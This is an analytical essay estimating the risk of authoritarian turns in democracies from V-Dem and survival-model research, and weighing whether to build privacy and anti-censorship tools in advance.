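# How likely an authoritarian turn in today's democracies is, and whether that justifies building protective technology now

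## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An authoritarian turn is a democracy's change to a government that voters can no longer remove through fair elections. Political scientists also call it democratic breakdown. Some engineers and writers argue that people in democracies should prepare for one by building protective technology now, meaning messaging that only the recipient can read, networks that are hard to censor, and databases that hold little a later government could misuse. They reason that tools and records outlast the government they were made under, and that protection may be much harder to build or spread once a hostile government holds power. Critics doubt that a turn is likely in an established democracy, or that software would do much against a state with police and prisons. Others object that the same tools hinder legitimate governments.

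Few people argue both that an authoritarian turn is likely and that it justifies building protective technology now. Alyssa Vance (2023), in *The Dictatorship Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that most Western democracies would probably become fascist dictatorships within a decade. Vance wanted readers to factor this into their plans, but the post focuses on the danger rather than on protective tools.

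Since 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has promoted "d/acc", a programme of selectively speeding up technology that helps people defend themselves without a central protector. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the aim as safety that does not depend on "the good guys" being in charge, since the danger often comes from the centre. In April 2025 Buterin extended the case to privacy, which CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls for stronger privacy protections* summarised as a safeguard for decentralization, innovation and freedom. Buterin does not estimate how likely a bad government is, and the argument is meant to hold under any government.

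*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (May 2025), by Barez, Friend and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, makes a third version of the argument. It urges machine-learning researchers to work more on privacy, on explaining automated decisions, and on tools that let citizens confuse surveillance systems. It also answers several objections, including that policy is the real bottleneck. The paper deliberately leaves "authoritarianism" undefined and declines to sort countries into authoritarian and democratic. Its examples include a secret Dutch system that scored people for welfare fraud and live facial recognition at protests in London. It argues that the harm is already happening in democracies, so the case for safeguards does not depend on a future authoritarian turn.

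The forecast comes from one source and the discussion of protective technology from others, and they define an authoritarian turn differently. Combining them requires a definition strict enough to count cases.

### What counts as a turn

The most widely used counts come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem turns the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts into scores and sorts countries into four regime types. The table shows the classification for the end of 2025 from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

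| Regime type | What defines it | Example | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | Denmark | 31 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | Brazil | 56 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness for them to count as democratic | Türkiye | 57 |
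| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China | 35 |

An authoritarian turn is a move from the upper two rows to the lower two. Most turns that begin with an elected government end in electoral autocracy, which is close to what the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call competitive authoritarianism.

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of democracy, led by an elected government, and it may stop short of an authoritarian turn. In the usual sequence, as Vance describes it, a populist leader wins a fair election, then gradually uses the state to tilt the next one by redrawing districts, taking over media and capturing courts or electoral commissions. Nord and colleagues moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, the first time in over 50 years that it had lost the higher status. Their score for the legislature's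 power to check the president fell by a third in a single year. Their scores for elections barely moved, so by this measure the country was backsliding but had not made an authoritarian turn.

A military coup against an elected government also produces an authoritarian turn, but faster. A coup by one junta against another does not, because there was no democracy to lose. Only six one-year falls in V-Dem's liberal democracy score since 2000 were larger than the American one. Five were military coups, including Myanmar's in 2021 and Thailand's in 2006 and 2014, and the sixth was Tunisia's self-coup, in which the president seized powers that the constitution gave to others. Recent declines as large as the American one have more typically taken about a decade. Engineers might have time to respond to a decline that slow, but not to a coup that takes days.

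The remaining category is ordinary bad government. Vance insists that "dictatorship" means a change in the form of government, not foolish policies such as banning Bitcoin. A government can be corrupt or cruel, and run surveillance that a court later condemns, and still be voted out at the next election. The Dutch scoring system and the London cameras belong in this category, however serious they are.

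None of this depends on ideology. Vance thinks the far right is a much more likely source of an authoritarian turn in today's West than the left, but calls Venezuela's Hugo Chávez a left-wing populist authoritarian. V-Dem classifies both Venezuela and Türkiye as electoral autocracies.

Borderline cases caused the sharpest exchange under Vance's post. Vance had offered Narendra Modi's India, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Türkiye and Viktor Orbán's Hungary as recent examples. One commenter replied that Erdoğan had just narrowly won an election and everyone had expected him to step down if he lost, that opposition parties governed many Indian states, and that Hungary still had a viable opposition. V-Dem classed all three countries as electoral autocracies at the end of 2025. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether unfair elections that the government could still lose are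 enough for democracy. Under the definition used here they are not, because it requires that the government can be removed fairly.

A wide definition makes an authoritarian turn more probable, but it also makes the average turn milder than the word "dictatorship" suggests, because it includes countries where opposition newspapers still publish and opposition mayors still hold office. Anyone who takes the probability from the wide definition and the harm from the narrow one (Vance's illustrations include Franco's camps and Pinochet's torture chambers) will overstate the case for preparing. The definition also affects how Vance's forecast looks so far. Two and a half years into its decade, V-Dem counted every country in Western Europe and North America as a democracy, which was true of no other region.

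The line between democracy and autocracy is also blurry. Nord and colleagues put 13 democracies so close to it that they might be autocracies, and 8 autocracies, including Mexico, so close that they might be democracies. Depending on how those cases are classified, the world had between 74 and 95 democracies, with 87 as the best estimate. A country can therefore be reclassified with little change in how it is governed.

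V-Dem calls a sustained and substantial fall in a country's democracy score an autocratization episode, and gives each episode a start and an end year. It adds up yearly falls of more than 0.01 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, and records an episode once they total more than 0.1. An episode can begin in a democracy or an autocracy. If democracy recovers soon afterward, the decline and recovery together are called a U-turn. Brazil and Poland are recent cases.

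### From a yearly risk to a risk over decades

Forecasts come in different time spans, and a common unit helps. The hazard, written h, is the chance that a democracy still standing at the start of a year breaks down during it. The democracy gets through the year with probability 1 − h. If the hazard is the same every year, it gets through n years in a row with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of a breakdown somewhere along the way is whatever is left:

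P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

| Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |

With a yearly hazard of either 0.1% or 1%, a country will almost certainly not turn authoritarian this year. Over 25 years, however, the chance is about one in forty at 0.1% and more than one in five at 1%. The formula can also convert the probability over a longer period into a yearly hazard, which is useful for checking bold claims. For example, a 50% chance of a turn within ten years implies a hazard of about 6.7% a year.

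A constant hazard is a simplification, because the risk of breakdown varies between countries and over time. Vance notes that very poor states are prone to military coups, while richer ones tend to lose democracy through backsliding. Denmark also faces a lower risk than a ten-year-old democracy with a restless army. V-Dem counted 12 countries in autocratization episodes in 2005, 50 in 2021 and 44 in 2025. Those figures include autocracies growing harsher and declines that never reach breakdown, so they don't measure the hazard directly, but they are hard to reconcile with a constant risk.

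The hazard probably varies most over time within a single country. It should be tiny under a government that accepts losing elections, and jump when a leader who won't accept losing takes office. An average of 1% a year may reflect many quiet years and a few very dangerous ones, rather than a steady risk. This matters for deciding when to build, because the dangerous years may be recognizable.

When h is uncertain but fixed, putting its average value into the formula always overstates the risk over long periods. Suppose someone thinks a country's true hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The risk over 25 years is 2.5% in the first case and 72% in the second, so the overall risk is the average of the two, 37%. Averaging the hazards first gives 2.55%, and putting that into the formula gives 48%.

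P is the chance that a breakdown happens, however long it lasts. A country that turns authoritarian in year ten and recovers in year thirteen counts the same as one that never recovers, although protective tools would be useful for far longer in the second.

### What the technology blocks

Resistant technology means tools and system designs that make surveillance, censorship or repression harder for whoever governs. It is easiest to sort by what it blocks.

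Some protective technology stops the state from reading messages. With end-to-end encryption, as in the messaging app Signal, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company running the app has nothing readable to hand over. Encryption doesn't protect the message once it is on the recipient's screen. Neha Narula (2025), who works on cryptographic privacy tools, points out that disappearing messages don't help once somebody takes a screenshot or adds a reporter to the chat by mistake.

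Other tools work against censorship. Tor, a free network run largely by volunteers, passes a user's traffic through a chain of computers, so a censor watching the user's connection sees a link to the first computer but not to the banned newspaper at the end. A censor can block the computers it knows about, and the network can respond by adding new ones that the censor hasn't identified.

Another group of tools prevents the state from identifying people. The secret ballot is the oldest in common use, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025), the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, lists it beside closing a door as a kind of privacy that people take for granted offline. A zero-knowledge proof is a digital tool of this kind, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. With one, a person could prove citizenship to an online poll without giving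 a name. But, as Narula notes, the proof does not establish that the underlying data are accurate, and some authority must supply them. If that authority is a government that strikes its opponents off the citizens' register, they will be shut out of the poll even though the proof system works correctly.

The last kind limits the use of data already collected. For example, a transit agency that deletes travel-card records after a month has no ten-year history for a later government to search. If an organisation needs statistics, it can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to limit what anyone can work out about one person from the totals.

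Timing matters more for this last group than for the others. A dissident can install an encrypted app the week after a turn, if the app exists and the network still carries it, but nobody can go back and delete a database that the new government already holds. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, the legal scholar Eric Alston and the political scientist Federica Carugati describe the same problem in law. They say that each new technology lets the state see more, and that legal corrections come late and apply only to the future, so the state keeps the data it has already gathered.

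Barez and colleagues also want certified explanations of automated decisions, so that a court can tell whether a system relied on, say, ethnicity. This is a sensible safeguard during backsliding, while judges are still independent. It would do much less after an authoritarian turn, because it works only if somebody has the power to overrule the government. Barez and colleagues concede that determined authorities could ignore audit evidence, ban the tools, or force people to hand over data at the point of collection.

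People who work with the technology disagree about whether protecting privacy is worth the effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* describes two opposing reactions. One, common in the industry, is that privacy is already gone and people should get used to it. The other is that privacy has never mattered more and that people can and must defend it.

### Four things the evidence has to settle

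The case for building protective technology now depends on four matters, and strong support on one does not make up for a lack of support on another.

Part of the question is how likely an authoritarian turn is. The usual starting point is a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in a chosen group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The estimate depends heavily on which group is chosen. The United States might belong with all democracies since 1900, only with rich ones that have lasted fifty years, or only with those where an elected leader is already attacking the courts, and each choice gives a different base rate. Forecasters can adjust a base rate by judgment. Their track record then matters, especially their calibration, meaning whether the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

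The benefit of the tools is the difference between an authoritarian turn with them and one without them. A working network that the government blocks in its first month adds little, and so does an app that only a few thousand specialists use.

Whether to build now or wait depends on how lead time compares with warning time. Lead time is the years from starting work on a protection to its wide use. Warning time is the years between clear signs of an authoritarian turn and the point where building or spreading protection becomes hard. If warning time is reliably longer than lead time, waiting is cheaper, since nobody pays for protection in countries that never show the signs. Privacy tools may have a shorter lead time than legislation because, as Alston and Carugati point out, they spread as fast as people adopt them and need no parliament. Buterin, writing about how to slow dangerous AI, says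 one year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. If that also holds for privacy tools, a late start is less of a handicap than it looks. But wartime effort usually has the government's support, and here the government would be the opponent.

The last term, cost and harm, covers more than engineers' salaries. Alston and Carugati stress that a state has to see something of its citizens in order to tax them, enforce the law and protect them, and a tool that hides citizens from a bad government also hides them from a good one. By the hazard formula, a democracy with a yearly hazard of 1% has a 78% chance of getting through 25 years without an authoritarian turn, in which case the tools will have constrained only a government that voters could remove. Whether that counts as a cost is disputed. Alston and Carugati argue that people who know they are under heavy surveillance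 censor themselves and withdraw from public life, so some protection benefits a healthy democracy too. The larger this benefit, the lower the break-even probability, which is the chance of an authoritarian turn above which building now is the better choice. If the benefit alone outweighs the costs, the break-even probability is zero and the decision hardly depends on the forecast.

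## Counts of past democratic decline and what share ended in autocracy

Calculating a base rate requires a list of the democracies that broke down and a list of all the years in which a democracy could have broken down, whether or not it did. Most estimates take both from V-Dem, so their accuracy depends on how well V-Dem turns opinions about politics into a record of events.

### From expert ratings to episodes

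V-Dem asks country experts to rate specific features of a country's politics, such as how far the legislature investigates the executive and how hard the government tries to censor the media. Most ratings use a scale from 0 to 4. Nord and colleagues report that the experts have spent an average of 30 years in the country they rate and that 77% have a doctorate.

Experts use the scale differently, so one may give a 3 where another gives a 2. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model to estimate from their ratings the true value, which nobody can observe directly. The model also estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. Each estimated value has a margin of error, so the number of democracies is a range.

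V-Dem then groups the estimates into five components of electoral democracy: the right to vote, rule by elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The electoral democracy index is half the weighted average of the five plus half their product, so weakness in one component pulls the whole index down. A country that scores 0.8 on all five has an average of 0.8 but a product of 0.33, which gives an index of 0.56.

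V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of elections only in years when a country votes, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 election. V-Dem also recalculates the entire dataset every year, which changes the counts for past years.

*Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, describes a dataset that uses index scores to identify 680 episodes of change towards or away from democracy between 1900 and 2019. An autocratization episode ends when the index goes five years without another yearly fall of at least 0.01, rises by 0.03 in a single year, or rises by 0.1 over five years. A democracy breaks down during an episode if it becomes a closed autocracy, holds at least one election as an electoral autocracy, or spends five years as one. A brief dip into electoral autocracy is not enough by itself. Zambia, for example, slipped back into electoral autocracy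 in 2025, but V-Dem has not recorded a new breakdown because Zambia has not yet held an election as one.

These rules identify an episode only after a country has declined substantially. V-Dem added Croatia to its list of autocratizing countries only with the 2025 data, but dated the start of the decline to 2012. At the end of 2025, another 24 countries had lost between 0.05 and 0.1 points, and some of them will never reach the threshold.

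### The net fall and the yearly rate of breakdown

Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016. That is a net loss of about 1% a year, which understates the risk of breakdown because it subtracts new democracies from those lost and leaves out breakdowns that were later reversed. Mauritius, one of Africa's longest-lived democracies, became an electoral autocracy in 2023 and a democracy again in 2025, so comparing 2016 with 2025 misses its breakdown. The same calculation for 1975 to 2016, when the number of democracies rose from 36 to 95, gives a negative risk, which is impossible.

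The 44 autocratizing countries do not give a base rate either, since 16 were already autocracies when their decline began. Of the 28 that began as democracies, 15 have broken down and 13 remain democracies. V-Dem identified eight of those 13 as autocratizing only this year or last. The list also drops countries once their decline ends, whatever the outcome. Russia and Türkiye are no longer on it because they are now settled autocracies.

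*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) is the best starting point for the gross rate of breakdown. It identifies 96 episodes of democratic decline that began in a democracy between 1900 and 2019, in 64 countries. Twelve were still running at the end of 2019, and 65 of the other 84 had ended in breakdown. The paper also counts 4,374 country-years (one democracy in one year) outside an episode and 516 within one. Both totals may include the 96 years in which an episode began, so the true sum is between about 4,800 and 4,900. Dividing 65 by that sum gives a hazard of 1.3% to 1.4% a year, which by the hazard formula is about a 29% chance of breakdown over 25 years.

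More recent figures support the same conclusion. Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg (2025), in the V-Dem policy brief *U-Turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, count 41 democratic breakdowns between 1994 and 2023. If there had been 95 democracies throughout those 30 years, that would be 1.4% of democracies a year. There were fewer, so the true rate was somewhat higher, perhaps 1.5%.

The yearly risk that a democracy begins to decline has risen since 1993, though much less than the number of new episodes of decline. Boese and colleagues found 0.4 new episodes a year in democracies before 1993 and 2.27 a year afterwards, almost a sixfold rise. But the later period also had far more democracies. Each period contains about half of the country-years at risk, so the chance that a given democracy entered an episode in a given year rose from roughly 1.7% to 2.7%. Breakdowns rose from 29 to 36,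 not counting 12 episodes that were still unfinished.

### Why one study finds 23% and another 73%

Two figures from the same research group seem to contradict each other. Boese and colleagues report that only 23% of democracies that begin to autocratize avoid breakdown, while later work by Nord and others reports that 73% of recent episodes of autocratization end in a U-turn back toward democracy.

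The 23% is the 19 episodes that democracy survived divided by the 84 finished episodes. Boese and colleagues leave out the 12 unfinished episodes because their outcomes are unknown; including them lowers the share to 20%. The denominator also excludes the great majority of democracies, which never had an episode. In a typical year, about 98% of democracies that are not in an episode do not enter one. The 23% therefore describes only countries that have already lost at least 0.1 points. It also includes coups, where decline and breakdown can come in the same year, leaving no chance to stop the decline before democracy breaks down.

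The U-turn figure comes from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), which counts a decline as a U-turn if democratization followed within five years of its end. By that test, 48% of episodes since 1900 were U-turns, as were 70% of those in the last 30 years. The version published in *Democratization* in 2025 puts the second figure at 73%. Unlike Boese and colleagues, Nord and colleagues include declines that began in autocracies, and they count a recovery whether or not democracy collapsed first. Of their 98 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, only 44 began in a democracy, and in 39 of those 44 democracy broke down before it returned.

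Nord and Lindberg count 64 episodes of democratic decline between 1994 and 2023 that began in democracies, and follow each one past any breakdown. Of the 49 with a known outcome, democracy broke down in 41. It later returned in 54% of those breakdowns, or about 22 cases.

| Outcome of episodes that began in a democracy, 1994–2023 | Episodes | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline stopped before breakdown | 8 | 16% |
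| Democracy broke down, then returned in a U-turn | about 22 | 45% |
| Democracy broke down and no U-turn has restored it | about 19 | 39% |

Only the first row answers Boese and colleagues' question. The first two rows add up to about 61%, and most of the remaining gap to 73% comes from declines that began in autocracies. In Thailand, for example, the 2014 coup replaced an electoral autocracy with military rule, and the 2019 election restored electoral autocracy. That is a U-turn under V-Dem's rules, though Thailand was not a democracy at any point in it.

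The shares are accurate only to within a few percentage points. Nord and Lindberg themselves give 42% for the middle row. They also count only nine democracies since 1900 that stopped a decline before breakdown, while Boese and colleagues counted 19 over a slightly shorter period. V-Dem's yearly revisions probably explain some of the difference. By either count, most democracies that declined far enough to count as an episode broke down.

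Whether a breakdown is brief or lasting matters greatly when deciding whether to build protective tools. Democracies that recover tend to do so quickly, on average about five years after the decline began. Nord and Lindberg know of no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that regained its former level after an episode lasting more than a decade. If a little under half of breakdowns last, the risk of a lasting authoritarian turn is about 0.7% a year, or 16% over 25 years, compared with roughly 30% over 25 years for any authoritarian turn. The estimate for lasting turns may be somewhat too high, because the most recent breakdowns have had little time to reverse.

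### Whether recoveries last

It may also be too low, because some recoveries fail. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr studied countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994. Nearly 90% did not hold their recovered level of democracy for five years after the recovery ended. They argue that many apparent recoveries are only upswings in ordinary political volatility, and that even a short authoritarian period has lasting effects, such as repressive laws that later governments find hard to repeal.

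This and the finding of Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues that 93% of U-turns restore or improve on the earlier level of democracy can both be true, because the 93% is measured at the end of the recovery and the 90% five years later. V-Dem dates the end of a recovery to the last year in which the country was still improving. That year is usually a peak, from which scores tend to drift down, so the timing favours the critics a little. Their objection is much stronger if most of the 90% are serious relapses than if most are small declines of this kind.

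Recent recoveries from democratic decline have had mixed results. Zambia restored democracy by 2022 but lost that status again in 2025. Ecuador's recovery ended in 2022, and the country is now close to V-Dem's threshold for a new decline. The Maldives' scores fell after the 2023 election, but it is still a democracy and scores well above where it started. Poland's recovery continues, but its score remains below its 2015 level. Bianchi and colleagues are right that a U-turn may not last. A country that has recovered once should probably be counted again among the democracies at risk, with an above-average hazard of decline.

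### Whether the decline is real

All these counts rest on expert judgment, which alarming news may bias. In 2023, Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for democratic decline using indicators that require little judgment. Daniel Treisman summarizes their findings in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024). Incumbents around the world lose elections about as often as they used to, and those who win do not win by larger margins. Governments let opposition parties compete about as often as they did 10 or 20 years ago, and leaders have not become better at evading term limits. The evidence on press freedom is mixed, since the number of journalists in prison has risen sharply since the mid-2000s while the number murdered has fallen.

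Treisman thinks the alarm partly reflects how people reason. Coups and stolen elections are easier to imagine than ordinary politics, so they seem more likely, and bad news holds attention better than good. People also confuse how common a warning sign was among collapsed democracies with how often that sign leads to collapse. Many collapsed democracies had polarised politics and cowardly party elites beforehand, but most countries with those features do not collapse. Treisman considers these explanations plausible but presents no evidence that they account for the present mood. Fear of collapse also has a long history of false alarms. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that democracy might prove a brief historical accident, and over the next ten years the number of democracies rose by 35. Treisman allows that fear may sometimes have prevented collapse.

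Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem scholars replied to Little and Meng that simple counts leave out much of what democracy consists of, and disputed the idea that growing pessimism among experts explains the trend. But in a commentary at the back of *Democracy Report 2026*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, including Knutsen, call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They object to weighting countries by population, which lets India and the United States drive the global trend. They also consider the cut-off points between regime types arbitrary, and the start and end dates of episodes arbitrary in many respects. Between 2024 and 2025 the average country's electoral democracy index slipped from 0.485 to 0.483, and in 175 of 179 countries the liberal democracy index did not change by a statistically significant amount.

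The same commentary helps explain how both sides can be right. In countries that still hold elections, average election quality has been flat for a decade. The decline is in freedom of expression and freedom of organisation, and more recently in rule by elected officials, mainly because of coups in the Sahel and parts of Asia. Little and Meng mostly counted things that happen at elections, so their indicators would miss much of this. Protective technology is meant for the part they would miss. Nord and colleagues find increased media censorship in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries and growing repression of civic groups in 30.

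Their indicators are also a limited guide to the base rate. How often incumbents lose is closely tied to what an authoritarian turn means, so a flat trend is reassuring about the world in general. But 41 breakdowns in 30 years is little more than one a year, so a worldwide average could stay flat while governments in a handful of countries made themselves impossible to remove.

Other datasets do not settle the matter. Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of a November 2023 talk by Treisman, says that the share of countries that are democracies was at an all-time high in the Polity dataset, compiled by a separate group of researchers, and at worst on a plateau in V-Dem's. V-Dem and the American organisation Freedom House had also downgraded partly different sets of countries. Kaufman (2025) accepts that the outright collapse of democracy is far from catastrophic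 in scale, but objects that counts of collapse leave out a much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short of it. Leaving those episodes out is correct when calculating a yearly rate of authoritarian turns, but would be a mistake when estimating how much governments harm their citizens' freedoms.

### How far the answer moves with the reference class

The hazard of 1.3% to 1.5% is an average over very different countries, from interwar Europe to present-day West Africa, and it changes a great deal when calculated for a narrower group.

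Old, rich democracies have the lowest rate of breakdown. None of the 22 countries that V-Dem places in Western Europe and North America has had an authoritarian turn since southern Europe's dictatorships ended in the 1970s. From 1980 to 2025, that is about 1,000 country-years without a breakdown. The risk could still be as high as about 0.3% a year, based on a common rule of thumb that when an event has never happened in n trials, the upper limit of the plausible range for its probability is about 3/n. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but neighbouring democracies face the same shocks, so the real limit is higher.

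V-Dem now classes one member of the European Union, Hungary, as an electoral autocracy. The EU has had between 25 and 28 members since its 2004 enlargement, which adds up to about 590 country-years, so the rate of breakdown in this slightly wider group is 0.17% a year.

Age alone has protected democracies less well. Of three African countries that V-Dem describes as long-standing democracies, Botswana's democracy has lasted more than 50 years, The Gambia's fell to a coup in 1994, and Mauritius's broke down in 2023.

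Democratic decline is more common under populist leaders. In a worldwide count published in 2018, Yascha Mounk and Jordan Kyle found that 23% of populist leaders caused significant backsliding, against 6% of other elected leaders. Backsliding is milder than breakdown, so the 23% is not the share of democracies that became autocracies. In 2024, the political scientist Kurt Weyland counted 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020, of which seven (17.5%) ended in authoritarian rule. The two shares are similar, but Weyland argues that democracy usually survives populism, while Mounk and Kyle stress that populists were about four times as likely as other leaders to damage it.

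The table puts the classes on one scale. For populist governments the yearly figure assumes that they last six years on average.

| Reference class | Breakdowns | Yearly hazard | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America, 1980–2025 | 0 in about 1,000 country-years | 0 to 0.3% | 0 to 7% over 25 years |
| EU members, 2004–2025 | 1 in about 590 | 0.17% | 4% over 25 years |
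| All democracies, 1900–2019 | 65 in about 4,850 | 1.3% | 29% over 25 years |
| All democracies, 1994–2023 | 41 in at most 2,850 | at least 1.4% | at least 30% over 25 years |
| Democracies under a populist government | 7 of 40 governments | about 3% | 17.5% per government |
| Democracies in an autocratization episode, 1900–2019 | 65 in 516 | 12.6% | 77% per finished episode |

The highest yearly hazard in the table is more than 70 times that of the EU class. The gap comes from the choice of reference class, so more careful counting would not close it. At the end of 2025, the United States fit almost every row, including the top and bottom ones.

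The other rows still matter alongside the bottom one after a country enters an episode. Most of the 65 breakdowns happened in poorer or younger democracies, and the countries now autocratizing show the same pattern. Of the 28 that began as democracies, nine are EU members, the United Kingdom or the United States. One of those nine has broken down, compared with 14 of the other 19. This comparison makes the nine look safer than they are, because V-Dem identified six of them as autocratizing only with its 2025 data and their declines may have years to run. Boese and colleagues found that countries with longer experience of democracy were more likely both to avoid an episode and to survive one, while higher income was associated only with avoiding one.

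## Statistical models of how long democracies last

The United States fits several reference classes, and each gives a different yearly risk of breakdown. A survival model pools data from all democracies and estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers that risk. Medical researchers use the same kind of model to estimate how long patients will live, given their age and treatment.

In its common form, the model multiplies a baseline by one factor for each characteristic:

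h(t) = h₀(t) × r₁^x₁ × r₂^x₂ × …

The baseline h₀ can rise or fall with t, the number of years the democracy has lasted. Each x is a characteristic, such as economic growth in percent, and each r is a hazard ratio, the factor that multiplies the hazard when that characteristic rises by one unit. If the ratio for growth is 0.92, each extra percentage point of growth cuts the hazard by 8%. The software finds the ratios that make the recorded breakdowns and survivals most probable. A democracy that hasn't broken down when the data end counts only as having survived until then.

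### Income and survival

Much of this research goes back to *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997), which used data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 to study why rich countries are more often democratic. It concluded that democracies arise for reasons other than wealth but last longer in rich countries. It also reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, the year before its coup. Boix and Stokes (2003) argued that wealth also helps to create democracies, but this section concerns only how long they last.

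That threshold was the highest income at which a democracy had failed, until Türkiye's failed at a higher one. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) estimates that when Türkiye's democracy failed, some time between 2016 and 2018, the country was 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975. To find out whether Türkiye was an exception or an early sign of a trend, Brownlee and Miao analysed 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019, or 5,563 country-years. They estimated how likely an average electoral democracy of the early 21st century was to last 20 years at different levels of income, excluding oil income. The last column of the table converts their results into yearly hazards.

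| Income per head | Chance of lasting 20 years | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | slightly over one in three | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

Brownlee and Miao used a linear probability model, in which each factor raises or lowers the yearly risk of breakdown by a number of percentage points, whereas in a survival model each factor multiplies that risk. In their results, each doubling of income lowers the risk by a little over one point. A doubling from $20,000 to $40,000 would therefore push the predicted risk below zero, which is impossible. So their model supports the claim that rich democracies rarely fail, but it cannot distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 5,000.

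They also found that the yearly risk of breakdown was two percentage points higher between the world wars than in later decades. Since 2000 the yearly risk of a coup has dropped by 0.9 points and the risk of a takeover by an elected leader has risen by 0.6 points, so democracies are slightly safer overall. But a slow takeover by a government poses a different kind of problem for citizens than a coup does.

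The most disputed part of the article concerns backsliding. Brownlee and Miao count 30 periods of democracy with substantial backsliding between 2000 and 2019 and 28 that ended in breakdown. Only eight appear in both groups, so 22 of the 30 backsliding democracies survived. More than half of the 20 breakdowns without an earlier backsliding period were takeovers by elected leaders, so measured backsliding was a poor warning even of the kind of breakdown it should precede. Brownlee and Miao conclude that democracies usually survive backsliding.

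Mounk (2022), in *The Danger Is Real*, replied that this conclusion resulted from how they had classified countries. Their list of survivors included Brazil, Hungary, Poland and the United States, where the backsliding was recent or still under way, so it was too early to count them as survivors. The objection is strong against the figure of 22 out of 30. It is much weaker against the income estimates, because those count each year without a breakdown as one safe year and assume nothing about later years.

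Later events have partly supported each side. By V-Dem's scores, Brazil and Poland have since recovered, while the United States has declined much further. V-Dem had already stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in its *Democracy Report 2020*, two years before the exchange. Brownlee and Miao knew this, but noted that only one major research team had done so. They identified breakdowns using the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records whether countries meet set electoral conditions, such as holding competitive elections. This choice of index helps explain why 27% of their backsliding democracies broke down, compared with 77% of the finished episodes that Boese and colleagues counted using V-Dem's threshold for democracy.

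Mounk also argued that backsliding does serious harm even where democracy survives, citing the expulsion of a leading university from Hungary and rising communal violence in India. He accepted that affluence strongly predicts stability and thought it premature to call American democracy doomed, but rejected the idea that its survival was virtually certain. Another reply, *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), objected that Brownlee and Miao had not distinguished sharply enough between backsliding and breakdown. In their rebuttal, which the Journal of Democracy (2022) titled "A Quiet Consensus", Brownlee and Miao welcomed the common ground but warned against spending time and resources on "authoritarian ghosts".

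### Treisman's estimates for the United States

Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) gives the most detailed estimates for a single country. He fitted survival models using five definitions of democracy, with up to 4,148 country-years for each. The explanatory variables include income per head, growth, years of democratic experience, the number of past breakdowns, whether the country has a president, last year's democracy score and the average score of neighbouring countries.

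In the version that uses the Polity dataset, each past breakdown multiplies the hazard of breakdown by more than four. Doubling a country's income cuts the hazard by about a third. Each additional percentage point of economic growth cuts it by 8%, so a recession that takes growth from 2% to minus 10% makes breakdown almost three times as likely.

The same model can estimate the country's risk over two centuries from the American figures for each year. The hazard reached almost 1 in 25 at several points in the 19th century, around the Civil War and in the Gilded Age of the late 1800s. It later declined, rose somewhat in the Great Depression and then fell steadily. The V-Dem version peaks higher in the 1930s, at 1 in 8, largely because V-Dem counts the United States as a democracy only from 1921, after women won the vote. The model therefore treats it as a young democracy in an economic collapse.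 The estimates for the latest years in the 2021 data were far lower.

| What counts as failure | Estimated yearly hazard, United States | Same hazard over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below Polity's line for democracy | 0.04% | 1% |
| Falling below V-Dem's line for democracy | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| Losing Freedom House's "free" status | 0.6% | 14% |
| No longer an electoral democracy on the Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 0.0005% |

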